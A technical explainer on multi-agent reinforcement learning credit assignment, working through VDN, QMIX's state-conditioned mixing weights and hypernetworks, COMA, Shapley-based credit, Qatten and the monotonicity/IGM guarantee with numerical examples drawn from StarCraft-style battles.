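# Credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning: state-conditioned mixing weights and the evidence from StarCraft benchmarks

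## Why a shared reward makes it hard to credit individual agents

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. After each step, the environment usually gives the whole team a single number, the reward, and every agent learns from it. The multi-agent credit assignment problem is to work out how much each agent's action contributed to that reward. Some methods compute a separate credit for each agent. Others, including the widely used QMIX, train a team value that combines one value per agent, and the credit is divided through that training. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on small battles in the video game StarCraft II.

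Suppose two allied units face one enemy that a single hit will destroy. One ally, the gunner, can fire or hold. The other, the scout, can advance or stay, but its choice doesn't affect the fight. Both learn from the team's reward, which is 10 if the enemy falls and 0 otherwise. Whether the scout advances or stays, it receives 10 when the gunner fires and 0 when the gunner holds. If the gunner chooses at random with equal probability, the scout's reward averages 5, and its variation between 0 and 10 is noise to the scout because the gunner's choice causes all of it.

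The noise in each agent's learning signal grows with the size of the team. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. It approximates the variance of one agent's learning signal as a term for its own exploration plus $N-1$ times a term for the exploration of others, where $N$ is the number of agents. If the two terms are equally large, teammates account for nine tenths of the variance in a team of ten. Measurements on teams of language-model agents in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) are consistent with this. For one role in the team, an estimate based on removing the agent was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times as noisy with nine.

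Besides adding variance, a shared reward can push an agent's learning in the wrong direction. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a simple example with two actions per agent, in which the chance of a learning step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance of the step shrinks. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-agent game in which the shared signal has the wrong sign for one agent. Agent 1 tries an action that would gain the team 5 if agent 2 behaved as usual, but agent 2 experiments at the same moment and the team loses 5. The shared signal then discourages both agents' actions, including agent 1's promising one.

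One remedy is to reward each agent for its own results. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, found that such local rewards can speed up learning, especially in large teams, but can also lead agents to settle on behaviour that is bad for the group. For example, a unit that earns points only for its own kills has no reason to draw fire away from a teammate. A shared reward reflects the team's goal, but makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed.

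### The setting and the learning rule

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the full journal account of QMIX, uses the following notation. The environment has a global state $s$ at each time step, but each of $n$ agents sees only a local observation, such as the units within its sight range. Agent $a$ chooses an action $u^a$ based on its local history $\tau^a$, which contains its observations and actions so far. The agents' actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{u}$. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $\mathbf{u}$, and gives the team a single reward $r(s,\mathbf{u})$. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, where a reward $k$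 steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million possible joint actions. Partial observation makes the problem harder. Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the difficulty of finding the best policy is essentially doubly exponential in the worst case, whereas it is only polynomial for a single agent that sees the full state.

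Most of the methods at issue here build on Q-learning. A single agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,u)$ of the discounted reward it can expect after taking action $u$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow Q(s,u) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u') - Q(s,u)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the target minus the old estimate. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the error is added to the old estimate. Suppose a unit walks into firing range. The old estimate for that move is 6, the move brings no immediate reward, the best next action has value 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is 9 and the TD error is 3, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 6.3. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network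 and trains it to minimize the squared TD error. An agent that cannot see the state uses its local history in place of $s$.

The walk into range is a case of credit over time, since a move with no immediate reward gains value from what it makes possible later. In Moghaddasi's (2026) *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, moving a crew towards a fire likewise earns nothing at that step but gets credit through the suppression that follows. Credit among agents is a separate problem that arises even without a delay. The battle with the gunner and the scout lasts only one step, and the scout's reward is still noise. In longer tasks the two problems compound, because the value that Q-learning passes back from later steps is also the team's. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore divides the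 reward across both time and agents.

Better credit assignment is possible because teams often train in a simulator, where the training program has access to everything. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, that program may use the global state, all local histories and all actions, provided that each finished agent can act on its own local history alone. Amato calls the idea quite vague and knows of no formal definition, but in practice the finished agents must act without any component that depends on the global state.

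### Independent Q-learning

The simplest baseline, independent Q-learning, uses no central information. Each agent keeps its own estimates $Q_a(\tau^a,u^a)$ and applies the update above with the full team reward as $r$, treating its teammates as part of the environment.

If both units in the small battle choose at random, the gunner's estimates settle around 10 for firing and 0 for holding. The scout's settle around 5 for both of its actions, which correctly makes it indifferent between them. Independent learning can therefore still work with a shared reward if the teammates' behaviour stays fixed, because the noise averages out over enough samples.

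The teammates are learning too. Suppose that early in training, the gunner fires half the time and the scout mostly stays put. Later, the gunner fires nine times in ten and the scout mostly advances. Staying has then earned about 5 on average and advancing about 9, so the scout learns to advance even though the gunner's firing caused the difference. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues call such signals spurious rewards in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). They cite an earlier result that independent Q-learners fail even on a two-agent game with three actions each and no state, because they cannot tell a teammate's exploration from chance in the environment. Independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee, even with unlimited exploration, but Rashid and colleagues note that it is often a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

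Treating the whole team as one agent avoids having teammates whose behavior keeps changing, but the number of joint actions again grows exponentially with team size. It also has a credit assignment problem, which Sunehag and colleagues call the lazy agent. In a two-player football team rewarded for goals, the weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

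### Value decomposition networks

Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, sit between these extremes. Each agent has a network that takes its local history and gives a number for each of its actions. The team value is the plain sum of the numbers for the actions taken:

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{a=1}^{n} Q_a(\tau^a,u^a)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ stands for all the local histories. Training applies the TD error to the sum, with the team reward in the target. The individual values have no targets of their own, so they rank an agent's actions but need not equal any expected reward. The literature therefore calls them utilities. After training, each agent takes the action with its highest utility. Because the team value is the sum of these utilities, the separate choices also maximise the total.

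In some tasks, the reward is a sum of parts, one for each agent, so the expected future reward splits exactly into the same parts. VDN also assumes that each agent's local history is enough to predict its part.

Now consider what one training step does. Write $y$ for the target and $\delta = y - Q_{tot}$ for the TD error. The loss is $\delta^2$, and its derivative with respect to any one utility is

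$$\frac{\partial\,\delta^2}{\partial Q_a} = -2\delta$$

The right-hand side contains neither $a$ nor $u^a$, so every utility receives the same TD error, whatever its agent did. If all utilities in the battle start at zero, and the gunner fires while the scout advances, the error is 10. With a step size of 0.1, the utilities of firing and advancing both rise to 1. Judging by this update alone, VDN does not assign credit to individual agents.

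The credit comes from fitting many joint actions at once. If the scout advances while the gunner holds, the reward is 0 but the prediction is 1, and the error of −1 reverses part of the earlier increase in the utility of advancing. If all four joint actions are tried equally often, the utilities settle at 7.5 for firing, −2.5 for holding and 2.5 for each of the scout's actions. These utilities add up to the correct reward for every joint action, with firing worth the full 10 more than holding and the scout's two actions worth the same.

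*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves that when agents choose their actions independently and try all of them, the best-fitting utility of an action is the average target when the agent takes that action, minus $(n-1)/n$ times the average target overall. Each agent's utilities can also include an arbitrary constant, as long as these constants sum to zero across agents. With two agents, if the average target is 10 when an agent fires and 5 overall, the utility of firing is 10 − ½ × 5 = 7.5. This amounts to comparing an action with what usually happens, although the comparison isn't explicitly programmed.

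Value decomposition gives the scout less noisy updates than independent learning does. Once the utilities have settled, the scout's update after a successful shot has an error of 10 − (7.5 + 2.5) = 0, because the gunner's utility already accounts for the reward. An independent scout keeps getting errors of +5 and −5 as long as the gunner acts at random. In the two-player maze games of Sunehag and colleagues, where each agent saw only a small window around itself, value decomposition did much better than either independent or fully centralised learning.

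The proof assumes that each agent's observation reveals the underlying state, which is rarely true of the tasks that motivate these methods. Wang and colleagues built a two-state game in which the fitted values grow without bound when the data come from uniformly random play and $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8. This does not happen when the data are close to the agents' current behaviour. VDN adds the agents' values, so it cannot express a reward that depends on how actions combine, and it does not use the global state. QMIX addresses both limitations by replacing the sum with a learned network.

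### Computing the credit explicitly

VDN and QMIX are implicit methods. According to *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), implicit methods do not aim to assess an individual action against a baseline, and most of them learn a decomposition of the team's value instead. Explicit methods calculate a credit for each agent and train the agent on it. Wang and colleagues' result blurs this distinction for VDN, whose utilities behave like a comparison with a baseline. The distinction is still useful because an explicit method has a stated definition of credit that an experimenter can check.

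A classic explicit definition of an agent's credit is the difference reward, from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. It is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action while everyone else acted as before. With "hold" as the default, the gunner's credit for the shot is 10 − 0 = 10, and the scout's is 10 − 10 = 0. An action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's reward. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) adds that the difference reward removes much of the noise from other agents. However, calculating it requires finding out what would have happened under the default action. Moghaddasi does this by replaying a step of a simulated wildfire, with the same random events, once without each agent's contribution, but few environments allow such replays. The credit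 also depends on the choice of default. If the designer had chosen "fire" as the gunner's default, the gunner would have received no credit for the same shot.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both the extra simulation and the default action. During training a central network, the critic, learns to predict the team's future reward $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ for a joint action. The credit of agent $a$ is

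$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big)$$

where $\pi^a$ gives the agent's current action probabilities and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ the actions of everyone else, which stay fixed. The subtracted term is the baseline: the predicted result if the agent had drawn its action afresh from its own habits. For a gunner that fires half the time, the shot earns 10 − (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 5. The scout earns 10 − (½ × 10 + ½ × 10) = 0. Once the gunner fires nine times in ten, the same shot earns only 1, since it is close to what the gunner would have done anyway. All this rests on the critic's predictions for actions nobody took. On the wildfire task, Moghaddasi found critics that predicted the team's return well and yet assigned credits 9 to 42 times too large.

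Changing one agent at a time can give misleading credits when agents' contributions depend on each other. Suppose two gunners fire at the same weak enemy and either shot would have destroyed it. Remove one gunner and the reward is still 10, so each has a difference reward of zero, although together they earned all 10. If instead the enemy falls only to both shots, each gunner is credited with 10 and the credits add up to twice the reward. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit, gives each gunner 5 in both cases. It is a weighted average of how much an agent adds to each subset of its teammates, which equals the average over all orders in which the team could assemble. The credits always add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, and an agent that never changes the reward gets zero. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) brought the rule to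 multi-agent learning with a network that estimates what each agent adds as it joins. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a central critic to estimate the team's value when the agents outside a subset take default actions. The computation needed for the exact value grows factorially with the size of the team, so they average over a random sample of subsets. Sampling reduces the growth to polynomial, but Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the sampled version no longer guarantees equal credit for equal contributions.

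## How QMIX turns the global state into mixing weights

VDN adds up the agents' utilities in the same way in every state. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, whose weights depend on the global state. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the state as input and output those weights. The mixing network and the hypernetworks are used only during training. Afterwards, each agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility, as in VDN.

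### From local histories to a team value

As in VDN, each agent's network turns that agent's local history into one utility per action. At each time step, a recurrent layer combines the agent's current observation and previous action with a 64-dimensional hidden state from the previous step, so the network doesn't have to process the whole history again. In the StarCraft experiments, all agents share one set of parameters, but the network also receives a label identifying the agent, so a healer and a gunner can behave differently.

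Training then picks out the utility of the action that each agent actually took. For $n$ agents this gives a list $\mathbf{q} = (Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$, which is all that the mixing network receives from them. The mixing network has one hidden layer, with 32 units in the StarCraft experiments, and computes

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^\top\, \mathrm{ELU}\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s)$$

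The matrix $W_1(s)$ has one row per hidden unit and one column per agent. The vector $\mathbf{w}_2(s)$ weights the hidden units' outputs, $\mathbf{b}_1(s)$ and $b_2(s)$ are biases, and ELU is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately.

QMIX trains hypernetworks that output the mixing weights and biases for each state, whereas training an ordinary network adjusts its stored weights directly. For a team of eight, the hypernetworks output 321 numbers per state: 256 entries of $W_1$, 32 of $\mathbf{w}_2$ and 33 biases. In the 2018 version, the hypernetworks for the weights were single linear layers. In the 2020 paper, Rashid and colleagues gave them a hidden layer of 64 units, so a weight can depend on combinations of features, such as low health together with a nearby enemy.

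The hypernetworks for $W_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ take the absolute value of their outputs, so a raw output of −0.8 becomes a weight of 0.8. Each utility then affects the team value only through non-negative weights and an increasing function, so raising a utility can never lower the team value. This monotonicity constraint ensures that the actions that maximise each agent's own utility also maximise the team value. The biases don't multiply any utility, so they can be negative without breaking the constraint.

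As an example, take a mixer with only two hidden units. The gunner's chosen action has a utility of 5 and the scout's has a utility of 3. In the current state, the hypernetworks output these weights:

| Hidden unit | Weight on gunner | Weight on scout | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both hidden biases are zero and the final bias is 1.2. Unit A receives 0.8 × 5 = 4, and unit B receives 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6. The ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the team value is 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.6 + 1.2 = 6. In another state, the same two utilities could give a very different team value.

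For negative inputs the ELU bends:

$$\mathrm{ELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > 0 \\ e^x - 1 & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A more common choice, the ReLU, outputs 0 for every negative input. That is risky here because the weights can't be negative, so when every utility is negative, only a positive bias can lift a hidden unit's input above zero. If the utilities in the example were −5 and −3, the hidden units would receive −4 and −1.6, and a ReLU would turn both into 0. The team value would then stay at 1.2 when the utilities changed slightly, and neither agent would learn from the error. The ELU's slope for negative inputs is $e^x$, which gets small but never reaches zero, so some of the error still reaches the agents. Rashid and colleagues chose the ELU for this reason.

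### Why the state is not an ordinary input

QMIX uses hypernetworks to turn the state into mixing weights, although it would be simpler to feed the state into the mixing network alongside the utilities. The mixing network's non-negative weights would then apply to the state as well, so the team value could never fall as any state feature rose. More health for an ally raises the team's prospects, but more health for an enemy lowers them, and the best distance from an enemy may lie somewhere in the middle. The hypernetworks' own weights can have either sign, so each mixing weight can rise or fall with any feature, constrained only by the final absolute value that keeps it non-negative.

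There is another reason, which applies even without the monotonicity constraint. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of giving a central critic the state $s$ and the agents' actions $\mathbf{u}$. When both are ordinary inputs, the first layer adds a function of one to a function of the other. With a hypernetwork, it multiplies them:

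$$\nu = f_s(s) + f_u(\mathbf{u}) \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial \nu}{\partial \mathbf{u}} = \frac{\partial f_u}{\partial \mathbf{u}}, \qquad\quad \nu = f_s(s)\,f_u(\mathbf{u}) \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\partial \nu}{\partial \mathbf{u}} = f_s(s)\,\frac{\partial f_u}{\partial \mathbf{u}}$$

The state drops out of this derivative in the sum, whereas in the product it scales the signal that goes back to the agents. The difference is one of degree, because the later layers of an ordinary critic are nonlinear and can bring the state back into the full gradient. According to the paper, the changed gradient also doesn't by itself guarantee better credit assignment.

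### One training step

QMIX learns from stored experience. The agents play a whole episode using only their own networks, and each agent takes either its highest-utility action or a random one. In the StarCraft experiments, the chance of a random action falls from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 time steps. The training program stores the episode, including the global states, in a memory of the latest 5,000 episodes. It then draws 32 episodes at random from this memory and uses them to update all the networks once.

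For every time step in those episodes, the program computes the agents' utilities for the actions they took and mixes them with the weights for that step's state. It compares the resulting team value with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{u}', s'; \theta^-)$$

where the primes mark the next time step and $\theta^-$ stands for the parameters of an older copy of all the networks. The program refreshes this copy every 200 episodes, so that the target doesn't shift with each update. The next state $s'$ goes through the copied hypernetworks, which means that the target usually has different mixing weights from the prediction.

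The maximum is over all joint actions, but the monotonicity constraint means that each agent's best action can be found separately. A team of eight agents with ten actions each therefore needs a search through 80 utilities instead of 100 million joint actions. To curb overestimates, the 2020 experiments also used double Q-learning, in which the current networks choose the next actions and the older copy evaluates them.

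Suppose the example step has a reward of 1, the best next team value is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The prediction was 6, so the TD error is 4. As in VDN, the loss is the squared TD error, here summed over the sampled steps.

### How the error reaches each agent

With $\delta$ again standing for the TD error, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to one agent's utility:

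$$\frac{\partial\,\delta^2}{\partial Q_a} = -2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a}$$

In VDN the last factor is always 1. For QMIX's two-layer mixer it is

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} = \sum_j w_{2,j}(s)\;\mathrm{ELU}'(z_j)\;W_{1,ja}(s), \qquad z_j = \sum_{a'} W_{1,ja'}(s)\,Q_{a'} + b_{1,j}(s)$$

where $j$ runs over the hidden units and $z_j$ is the input to unit $j$. Each term multiplies the weight from the agent to a hidden unit, the slope of the ELU at that unit, and the weight from the unit to the output.

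In the example both hidden inputs are positive, so both slopes are 1. The gunner's derivative is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the scout's is 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Multiplying the TD error of 4 by these derivatives gives 3.6 for the gunner and 0.4 for the scout, whereas under VDN each would get 4. If the utilities were entries in a table and the step size were 0.1, the gunner's would rise by 0.36 and the scout's by 0.04. If the agents share a network, the derivatives weight each agent's experience in the update, so the gunner's experience at this step counts nine times as much as the scout's, other things being equal.

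The two parts add up to 4 only because the derivatives happen to add up to 1, which QMIX doesn't require. Derivatives of 3 and 2 would give the agents errors of 12 and 8. The mixer therefore scales the error for each agent, whereas the Shapley value divides a fixed total reward among them. The derivatives also can't be negative, so at any one step the mixer can shrink an agent's signal but can't reverse it. In the game from Ji and colleagues, where one agent's bad experiment hides how good its teammate's action was, a negative TD error would still push both utilities down, though perhaps by different amounts.

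The split also depends on the utilities, because they affect each ELU's slope. With utilities of −5 and −3 and the same weights, the derivatives fall to about 0.035 and 0.020, and their ratio drops from 9 to less than 2. The hidden biases $\mathbf{b}_1(s)$ also affect the derivatives, because they shift the input at which each ELU's slope is evaluated, but the final bias $b_2(s)$ does not.

The same TD error trains the mixing weights. The push on the weight from agent $a$ to hidden unit $j$ is proportional to

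$$\delta\;w_{2,j}(s)\;\mathrm{ELU}'(z_j)\;Q_a$$

and passes back through the absolute value into the hypernetwork. For unit A in the example this gives 4 × 1 × 1 × 5 = 20 for the gunner's weight and 12 for the scout's. The gunner's weight gets the stronger push because its utility is larger. The update doesn't test what would have happened if the gunner had acted differently, as a difference reward would.

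A factorised value function can assign credit by scaling the error, but credit can also emerge from fitting many joint actions, as Wang and colleagues showed for VDN. QMIX also fits many joint actions, and it adds weights that can differ between agents and change with the state.

### What a state-dependent weight adds to a bias

VDN could also use the state by adding a state-dependent bias to its sum of utilities. A constructed example shows the limits of this approach. An agent faces either a real enemy or a decoy, and neither it nor its teammates can tell which. Attacking a real enemy earns the team 10, while attacking a decoy or waiting earns 0. The episode ends after one step, the teammates' actions have no effect, and the four combinations of state and action are equally common. The table gives the best-fitting predictions for three kinds of team value.

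| State and action | Reward | Sum without the state | Sum plus state-dependent bias | Sum with state-dependent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real enemy, attack | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Real enemy, wait | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Decoy, attack | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Decoy, wait | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| **Mean squared error** | | **12.5** | **6.25** | **0** |

Without the state, the best prediction for attacking is 5, the average of 10 and 0. It is wrong by 5 in two of the four cases, so the mean squared error is (25 + 25) / 4 = 12.5.

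A state-dependent bias can raise the team's predicted value against a real enemy, where the team does better on average. But it adds the same amount to attacking and waiting, so the predicted gap between them has to be the same in both states. The true gap is 10 against a real enemy and 0 against a decoy. The best single gap is 5, which makes every prediction off by 2.5 and gives a mean squared error of 6.25.

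The mixing weight multiplies the difference between an agent's utilities for attacking and waiting. If those utilities are 10 and 0, a weight of 1 when the enemy is real and 0 when it is a decoy fits all four cases exactly.

The weight also removes noise from the agent's learning signal. After the sum without the state has converged, the utility of attacking still receives errors of +5 and −5, depending on something the agent can't see. The bias reduces these errors to +2.5 and −2.5, and the weight reduces them to zero. Even before the prediction is accurate, a weight of 0 prevents outcomes with the decoy from changing the agent's utilities. This can be harmful if the hypernetwork wrongly outputs a weight of 0, because the agent then learns nothing in that state, however much its action matters.

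In this example the better fit doesn't change what the agent does. All three versions rank attacking above waiting, and the trained agent must act the same way in both states because it can't tell them apart. In longer tasks, though, the team value also supplies the targets for earlier steps, so its accuracy still matters. The best available action is worth 10 in one state and 0 in the other. The sum without the state gives 5 for both, and the version with the bias gives 7.5 and 2.5.

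The bias in this comparison is added after the mixing, like $b_2(s)$. A bias inside the ELU is more powerful because it can push a hidden unit far below zero, where the function is almost flat and differences in utility barely change the unit's output.

### The case for the design

The 2018 and 2020 papers criticise VDN because it ignores the state and because a sum can represent only a limited range of team values. They also suggest, less strongly, that QMIX learns how much each agent contributes. Evidence for one of these three claims needn't support the others.

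According to the claim about extra information, training should use the full state because the simulator already has it. In StarCraft, for example, an agent can't distinguish a dead teammate from one beyond its sight range. The state covers the whole map and includes each ally's cooldown, the time before it can fire again. A team value based on local histories alone has to average over such differences. This claim doesn't depend on how the team value uses the state, and even the simple bias in the decoy example halves the error.

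A monotonic mixer can represent more team values than a sum of the agents' utilities can. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both do. Choosing B adds 1 if the teammate chooses A and 7 if the teammate chooses B, a difference that a monotonic mixer can express but a sum can't. Rashid and colleagues argue that representing more team values makes the maximum team value more accurate and therefore improves the targets for earlier steps, which they illustrate with a two-step game.

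According to the QMIX paper, a mixing network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function if it has enough hidden units. The mixer used in StarCraft is more limited in any single state. It has only one hidden layer, and the slope of its ELU activation never decreases as the input grows, so a rise in one agent's utility adds at least as much to the team value when a teammate's utility is high as when it is low. The mixer can therefore closely fit the team value when killing an enemy takes two agents' shots, but not when either shot is enough and the second adds nothing.

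The derivative above shows that the error reaching each agent is scaled by a number that can change with the state, but the papers say little about this. The 2018 paper compares QMIX with methods that require the dependencies between agents to be specified in advance. It assumes instead that every agent always contributes, and that QMIX "learns the magnitude of its contribution in each state". The matching passage in the 2020 paper leaves this out. The number that scales an agent's error may not match the agent's contribution, because the loss only rewards accurate team values.

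For their ablations, Rashid and colleagues built variants of three simpler designs, which help test the claims about QMIX separately. VDN with a state-dependent bias uses the state but sends every agent the same error. A nonlinear mixer with fixed weights can represent more team value functions than a sum, but its weights don't depend on the state. A weighted sum with state-dependent weights uses the state and scales each agent's error, but it can't represent the game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 8.

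### Weights from attention, and alternatives to learning them

QMIX's hypernetworks output all the weights at once from a single description of the state. *Qatten* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) instead computes each agent's weight by comparing the state with that agent's own features, such as its position, health and cooldown. It does this with attention, the mechanism that language models use to calculate how relevant words are to each other. One network turns the state into a list of numbers called a query, and another turns each agent's features into a list called a key. The more closely an agent's key matches the query, the higher its score.

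A softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two agents, scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. Qatten does this four times in parallel, with separate parameters for each of these attention heads, and combines the results:

$$Q_{tot} = c(s) + \sum_{h=1}^{4} w_h(s) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_{i,h}(s)\, Q_i$$

Here $\lambda_{i,h}$ is agent $i$'s weight in head $h$, $c(s)$ is a state-dependent bias, and $w_h(s)$ is a non-negative weight for head $h$. The basic version sets every $w_h$ to 1, so the agents share a fixed total weight of 4. Yang and colleagues added learned head weights for the two hardest battles they tested, which removes that limit. All the weights are non-negative, so Qatten also satisfies the monotonicity constraint.

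For a given state, this formula is a weighted sum, without QMIX's nonlinear layer. Yang and colleagues justify it with a theorem that, close to the best joint action, any team value is approximately a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Each utility is nearly flat around its maximum, so weighted sums can approximate products of utilities there. If the maxima are 10 and 5 and the current utilities are 9 and 4.8, the exact product is 43.2, and the weighted sum 5 × 9 + 10 × 4.8 − 50 gives 43. However, the theorem assumes continuous actions, while StarCraft agents choose from a short list in which the second-best action may be far worse than the best. The theorem is therefore better read as a motivation for the design than as a guarantee.

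Both kinds of mixer are now used for teams of language-model agents. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents to choose among six ways of communicating, such as broadcasting to everyone or working alone. It uses QMIX's two-layer mixer, with a state containing all the agents' observations and some statistics about who is connected to whom. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces QMIX's mixer with one much like Qatten's, whose keys also describe each agent's communication partners. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 3.2 percentage points with one language model and 6.2 with another. The new system also changed how agents choose their partners, so these gains can't be attributed to the mixer alone.

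Li, Yu and colleagues also derive the update to the attention weights. When the TD error is positive, meaning the target is above the prediction, a head shifts weight towards agents whose utilities exceed its current weighted average. When the error is negative, it shifts weight away from them. For example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and utilities of 5 and 3, the average is 4.8, so a positive error shifts more weight to the first agent. As in QMIX, the update depends on the size of the utilities and doesn't compare an agent's action with an alternative.

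Another drawback of learned weights is that they start out random and must improve alongside the utilities they multiply. *QLLM* (2025) avoids this by having a language model write the function that combines the utilities, so the function needs no training. *QLLM* argues that having fewer parameters to train makes credit more precise early on. The credit then depends on how accurately the language model interpreted the task when it wrote the function.

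## What the monotonicity constraint guarantees, and what the state can change

QMIX trains a single team value, but each agent acts on its own utilities. This works only if the two agree about which actions are best. The property they need is called individual-global-max (IGM), a name that Son and colleagues introduced in 2019: the agents' separately best actions together form the best joint action. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an equality between two sets:

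$$\prod_{a=1}^{n} \arg\max_{u^a} Q_a(\tau^a,u^a) \;=\; \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})$$

The left side contains every joint action in which each agent takes one of its highest-utility actions. The right side contains every joint action with the highest team value. Both sides are sets because several actions can tie for best.

### Why monotonicity is enough

Rashid and colleagues prove that the monotonicity constraint gives this agreement by changing one agent's action at a time. Fix the state, so that the mixing network is a single function $f$ of the utilities. Take any joint action $\mathbf{u}$, and let $\hat{u}^a$ be the action with the highest utility for agent $a$. Replacing $u^1$ with $\hat{u}^1$ raises the first utility or leaves it unchanged, so the team value can't fall. The same holds for the second agent, and so on:

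$$f\big(Q_1(u^1),\,Q_2(u^2),\dots\big) \;\le\; f\big(Q_1(\hat{u}^1),\,Q_2(u^2),\dots\big) \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; f\big(Q_1(\hat{u}^1),\dots,Q_n(\hat{u}^n)\big)$$

The argument applies to any starting joint action, so no joint action has a higher team value than the one in which each agent takes its own best action.

In the two-unit mixer from the previous section, suppose the gunner's utilities are 5 for firing and 1 for holding, and the scout's are 3 for advancing and 2 for staying. If the gunner holds and the scout stays, the team value is 2.3. Switching the gunner to firing raises it to 5.9, and then switching the scout to advancing raises it to 6.

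Because of this agreement, finding the best next joint action for $n$ agents with $K$ actions each requires searching $nK$ utilities instead of $K^n$ joint actions. The search therefore grows linearly with team size, not exponentially.

The proof shows only that the agents' choices form a best joint action, which may not be the only one. If the scout's mixing weights are exactly zero, firing while advancing and firing while staying have the same team value. Only the first of these joint actions is then on the left side of the definition, though both are on the right. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a weaker definition, in which the left side only has to be a subset of the right. QMIX always satisfies this version, which is enough for finding the maximum. Strictly positive derivatives would give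 full equality. When an agent's weights are zero, however, any ranking of its actions satisfies the weaker definition, so the team value gives no information about how the agent should rank them.

IGM also does not guarantee that the team value is accurate. The agents' choices maximize the estimated team value, so they are optimal if that estimate matches the true value of every joint action, but may not be otherwise.

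### Theory for histories, code that uses the state

The definition above contains local histories and actions but no state. Rashid and colleagues state their theorem for a team value $Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})$, but the loss they minimise uses $Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u},s)$ because the hypernetworks take the state as input. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) point out this gap between theory and code in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They also find it in QPLEX, a later method whose theory uses the joint history but whose code uses the state.

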